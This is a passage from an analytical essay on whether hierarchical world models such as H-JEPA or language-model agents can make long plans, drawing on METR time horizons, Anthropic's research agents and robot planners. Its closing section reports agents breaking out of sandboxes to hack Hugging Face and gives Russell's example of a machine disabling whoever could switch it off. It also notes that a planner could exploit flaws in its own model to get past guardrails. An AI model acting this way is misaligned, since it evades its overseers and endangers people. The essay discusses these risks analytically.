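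LeCun's example of a trip to Paris shows why. Newark airport is west of his office and Paris is to the east, so he has to start by traveling away from Paris. A planner that looked only half an hour ahead and tried to reduce its distance to Paris would never leave for Newark, even if its predictions were good.

The claim is correct, but only for flat planners with a limited view and a misleading measure of distance. It supports hierarchy, because a subgoal such as "be at Newark" removes the problem. It also means that compounding errors only partly explain why long plans fail.

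He and colleagues show how much farther a planner could reach with more levels under ideal conditions. If the bottom level can reach goals H steps away and each of K upper levels can chain M subgoals, the planner can reach goals H × Mᴷ steps away. With H = 5, M = 4 and K = 3, that is 320 steps, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of levels. The proof requires the upper levels to correctly represent what the levels below can achieve. In their system, RS-JEPA, the upper levels learn this from records of where the lower levels ended up when given a subgoal.

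RS-JEPA succeeded on 50.7% of the tasks in LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated robot tasks, and lost most of its advantage when He and colleagues replaced its upper levels with ordinary world models. But RS-JEPA was allowed about 10,000 practice attempts for each set of tasks, whereas LeCun originally wanted machines to learn mostly by watching, with as few attempts as possible.

### How far this is from the original proposal

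The 2026 system largely leaves open how to choose subgoals. Its designers fix the time step of each level, so a subgoal falls due after each step whether or not anything important happens then. For the Paris trip, this would mean planning where to be at three o'clock and at four o'clock, although the useful subgoal is "at the airport". HWM also trains on waypoints that are random or evenly spaced. Zhang and colleagues list variable-length segments as future work.

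The steps are also short. In Li and colleagues' planner, the four levels advance 5, 10, 20 and 40 simulator steps at a time, and the top level plans at most 12 of its own steps. Adding levels doesn't necessarily extend how far ahead the planner looks, but it makes a plan of the same length easier to find. In the four rooms, the flat planner starts by looking 115 simulator steps ahead, which takes 23 predictions, while the four-level planner looks 120 steps ahead in three.

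Planning much further ahead would require different data. With the training method from the simulated tests, a top level with hour-long steps would need unbroken recordings of at least three hours. If the bottom level used steps of a fifth of a second, as in the robot videos, and each higher level doubled the step length, reaching hour-long steps would take about fourteen more levels.

Those recordings would also have to include actions, because H-JEPA, HWM and ID-WM all learn from observations paired with actions. LeCun's first question in 2022, whether a stack can learn from video, therefore remains partly open. H-JEPA also needs an image of the goal, which is easy to supply for a block on a table but harder for most tasks people want done. RS-JEPA can take a written instruction, which a separate network uses to predict the final latent representation.

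None of these tests compares H-JEPA with a language-model agent. The closest comparison is in HWM's robot experiment, where π0.5-DROID, a controller that takes its goal in words, succeeded 68% of the time with the cup and 36% with the box. The results are good evidence that levels help a JEPA to plan, but they don't show that an LLM can't do the same. The tasks are also all from the lower levels of a plan, such as walking down a corridor or opening a drawer, and none involves a higher-level decision like choosing an airline.

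## The case that language-model agents already plan, and what it means for forecasts

Language-model agents start with high-level decisions that people can put into words, a level of planning that H-JEPA has not reached. An agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools, memory and feedback. Many developers now have agents write a plan, split it into subtasks, hand those to other agents and revise the plan when the results come in. This looks a lot like hierarchical planning, and agents are completing much longer tasks than they could a year ago. LeCun replies that they succeed only in areas that happen to suit LLMs. Whether he is right matters for forecasts, because if LLMs lack an ability that long tasks require, their recent progress should stall.

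### An agent system that sets its own subtasks

Anthropic's engineers explained the research feature of their chatbot, Claude, in unusual detail in June 2025. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, it works roughly like this:

1. A lead agent reads the user's question, thinks through an approach and saves its plan to a separate memory. It needs the copy because the system cuts off its working text beyond 200,000 tokens.
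2. The lead agent splits the question into subtasks and starts a subagent for each.
3. The subagents search the web in parallel, evaluate what they find and report back.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more subagents or change its approach.
5. When it has enough material, another agent adds the citations.

The lead agent chooses the subtasks itself, whereas most of the hierarchical planners LeCun reviewed in 2022 needed a person to define them. The engineers fixed the number of levels, but H-JEPA also has a fixed number by design.

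It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from planning, and much of it may come from reading more. ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* reports that a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. But token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

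Early versions also planned badly. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the engineers as saying that agents started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for nonexistent sources. The engineers fixed this mainly by rewriting the prompts, so people supplied part of the planning skill.

The lead agent has no separate world model, so any prediction of where its actions lead happens inside the LLM. It also needs less foresight than a robot carrying a tray of glasses, because a bad web search wastes a few seconds and the agent can try another.

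### Tasks that take a person a day

The most widely cited evidence for the agents comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. It pays professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, runs the models on the same tasks and fits a curve. In simplified form, the probability that a model completes a task of length t is

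P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is one half. If b is 1, the model completes tasks a quarter of that length 80% of the time.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The horizon is measured by how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for 27 hours.

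METR avoids tasks that someone could easily split into independent pieces. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. To do this, an agent has to keep pursuing the same goal and choose each step in light of the earlier ones, which is the best reason to treat a long time horizon as evidence of planning.

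Ajeya Cotra of METR bases the case on particular tasks in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She points out that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents have also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect and the instructions were very precise.

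Completing a task doesn't show how an agent did it, though. An agent building a compiler can write some code, run it on test programs, fix whatever fails and repeat. This takes some planning, but possibly much less foresight than doing the same work without tests.

Tasks also vary in difficulty for reasons other than length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at random at every step, as in LeCun's formula, GPT-5 should have had mixed results on most of these tasks. It seems more likely that the model lacked particular skills that some of the tasks required. Planning could be one of them, but these figures can't show whether it is.

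Agents do worse when the work calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", an improvement on a year earlier, when models were clearly below it.

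They also do worse at real jobs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's highest figure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

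METR expects a gap like this. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while employees rely on background knowledge and often have to work out what a good result would be. Deciding what is worth doing is also the top level of a plan, and people still do most of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

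### Robots that take subgoals from a language model

LLMs have been choosing subgoals for robots since at least 2022, when Google researchers presented SayCan. Their robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". When someone asked for help with a spilled drink, an LLM estimated how likely each description was as the next step. A second network, trained on robot data, estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at that skill from where it stood. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, carried out the skill with the highest product, then repeated the process. On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, it picked a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time.

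Later systems dropped the fixed list. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, one model looks at the scene, plans the task and passes each step in plain language to a second model, which moves the robot. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, had combined both jobs in a single network, π0.5, that April. The network writes the next subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements. It cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

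The π0.5 researchers also tested a version that took its subtasks from GPT-4, which had no training on their robot data. That version did worse than all the others they compared. The result supports LeCun's view that text leaves out things a robot needs to know. But the best version was still a language-based model, with robot data added to its training.

Carrying out the subtasks remains difficult, and in the HWM experiment a version of π0.5 failed in most of its attempts with the box. But π*0.6, which Physical Intelligence presented in November 2025, learned partly from its own attempts, which roughly halved its failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

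### LeCun's reply

LeCun accepts that LLMs are good at code and mathematics, which are sequences of symbols. Dina reports that in Paris in July 2026 he said LLMs handle such sequences well but will not lead to real intelligence. He asks where the household robots are, and the cars that can learn to drive in as little time as a teenager.

Neither exists yet. Waymo has carried members of the public in driverless cars since 2020, but only within set service areas. By July 2025 its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver, far more experience than any teenager gets. The start-up 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, but planned to have remote operators help with chores the robot had not learned.

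However, these gaps have little to do with the upper levels of a plan. Navigation software has planned car journeys for decades, and the hard part of driving is recognising unusual situations and reacting to them in time. Household robots likewise struggle more with handling objects than with working out that the plates go in the dishwasher. LeCun's examples are weak evidence that LLMs can't plan, though they are good evidence that machines learn physical skills slowly.

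Another explanation for why LLMs do so well at code and mathematics is that a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to train models by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in these two areas. Like a program, a philosophical argument is a sequence of symbols, but a computer can't check it, and the models in METR's test were worse than people at judging one. This favours the explanation based on checking, and it suggests that LLMs will struggle with a good deal of office work as well as with physical tasks.

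### Forecasts and their record

If LLMs lack an ability that long tasks require, time horizons should level off at around the task length where that ability becomes necessary. Otherwise, growth can continue until something else stops it, such as the cost of training. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, relies on continued growth. It called METR's time-horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

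Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and now double about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to expand one kind of training, but it has not slowed yet.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times, however, could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute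 to 5-hour tasks. Above 30 minutes, though, each doubling in task length adds a similar amount of difficulty, which makes extrapolation somewhat safer.

A bigger doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimates the METR horizons from a separate index of AI capability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

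In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He cites METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, and considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Both conclusions could be right, since a company's models can improve quickly while its agents still fail at many everyday tasks.

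Some of the forecasts on each side have come due:

| Forecast | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: even a "GPT-5000" trained on text won't learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | January 2022 | Wrong; LLMs could answer this within about a year |
| LeCun: systems that plan their answers will arrive within a few years, with a design very unlike an autoregressive LLM | March 2024 | Right about the timing, wrong about the design |
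| LeCun: human-level AI will take at least a decade | March 2024 | Not due until 2034 |
| LeCun: within five years, nobody sensible will use LLMs as the central part of an AI system | January 2025 | Due in January 2030; the leading systems are still LLMs |
| METR: AI will do many month-long software tasks within five years | March 2025 | Due in March 2030; growth is ahead of the original trend |
| OpenAI: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Autumn 2025 | Met, by the company's own measurements |
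| Cotra: a top time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Very close, at 27 hours with a month left |

LeCun's forecast was about what a model could learn from text, and the only test he gave was a question about a table. This weakens any objection from him that a model could answer the question without understanding tables. He has a poor record of predicting what LLMs will never do, but it is too early to judge his forecasts about what will replace them.

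Forecasters who rely on time horizons have made mistakes too. In March 2026, after Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra decided her January forecast was much too low. She wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. On METR's new tasks, agents fail nearly that often, so her January forecast looks better than her March revision, although the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

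The next few doublings will be a better test. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours. Models would get there around September 2027 at the current rate, or in spring 2028 at the older rate of about one doubling every seven months. If growth stopped well short of a month and did not resume despite more training, LeCun's claim about a missing ability would look much stronger.

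### What planning has to do with risk

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His view of planning is part of the reason. In Seoul that month, according to iNews24, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control people, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces what people already know. He also expects gradual progress, with no sudden arrival of a superhuman machine. In his Harvard slides, he proposes that future systems that can plan have guardrails, which are extra terms in the cost function that penalise unsafe outcomes.

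The argument that AI isn't capable enough weakens as agents complete longer tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LeCun said of such incidents, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the attack, but if the agents worked out for themselves how to break in, they were choosing subgoals, which LeCun thinks they can't do.

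Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, worries about subgoals in particular. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that an AI pursuing a harmless goal "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Hinton was not responding to LeCun, but his worry also applies to LeCun's proposed remedy, H-JEPA, which is meant to make machines better at finding subgoals.

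Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put a similar objection to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019. Suppose a machine's only goal is to fetch coffee, and someone might switch it off. Its best plan then includes disabling that person first, if it can, because it can't fetch coffee once it's off. LeCun answered that designers would add a term to the goal to rule this out. Russell worries that people won't think of every term they need.

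Guardrails also depend on the world model, because the planner can only penalise harm that it predicts. Even if no one had left a term out, a capable planner could get past a guardrail by exploiting flaws in its own model, as the search in Caselli and colleagues' planner did.
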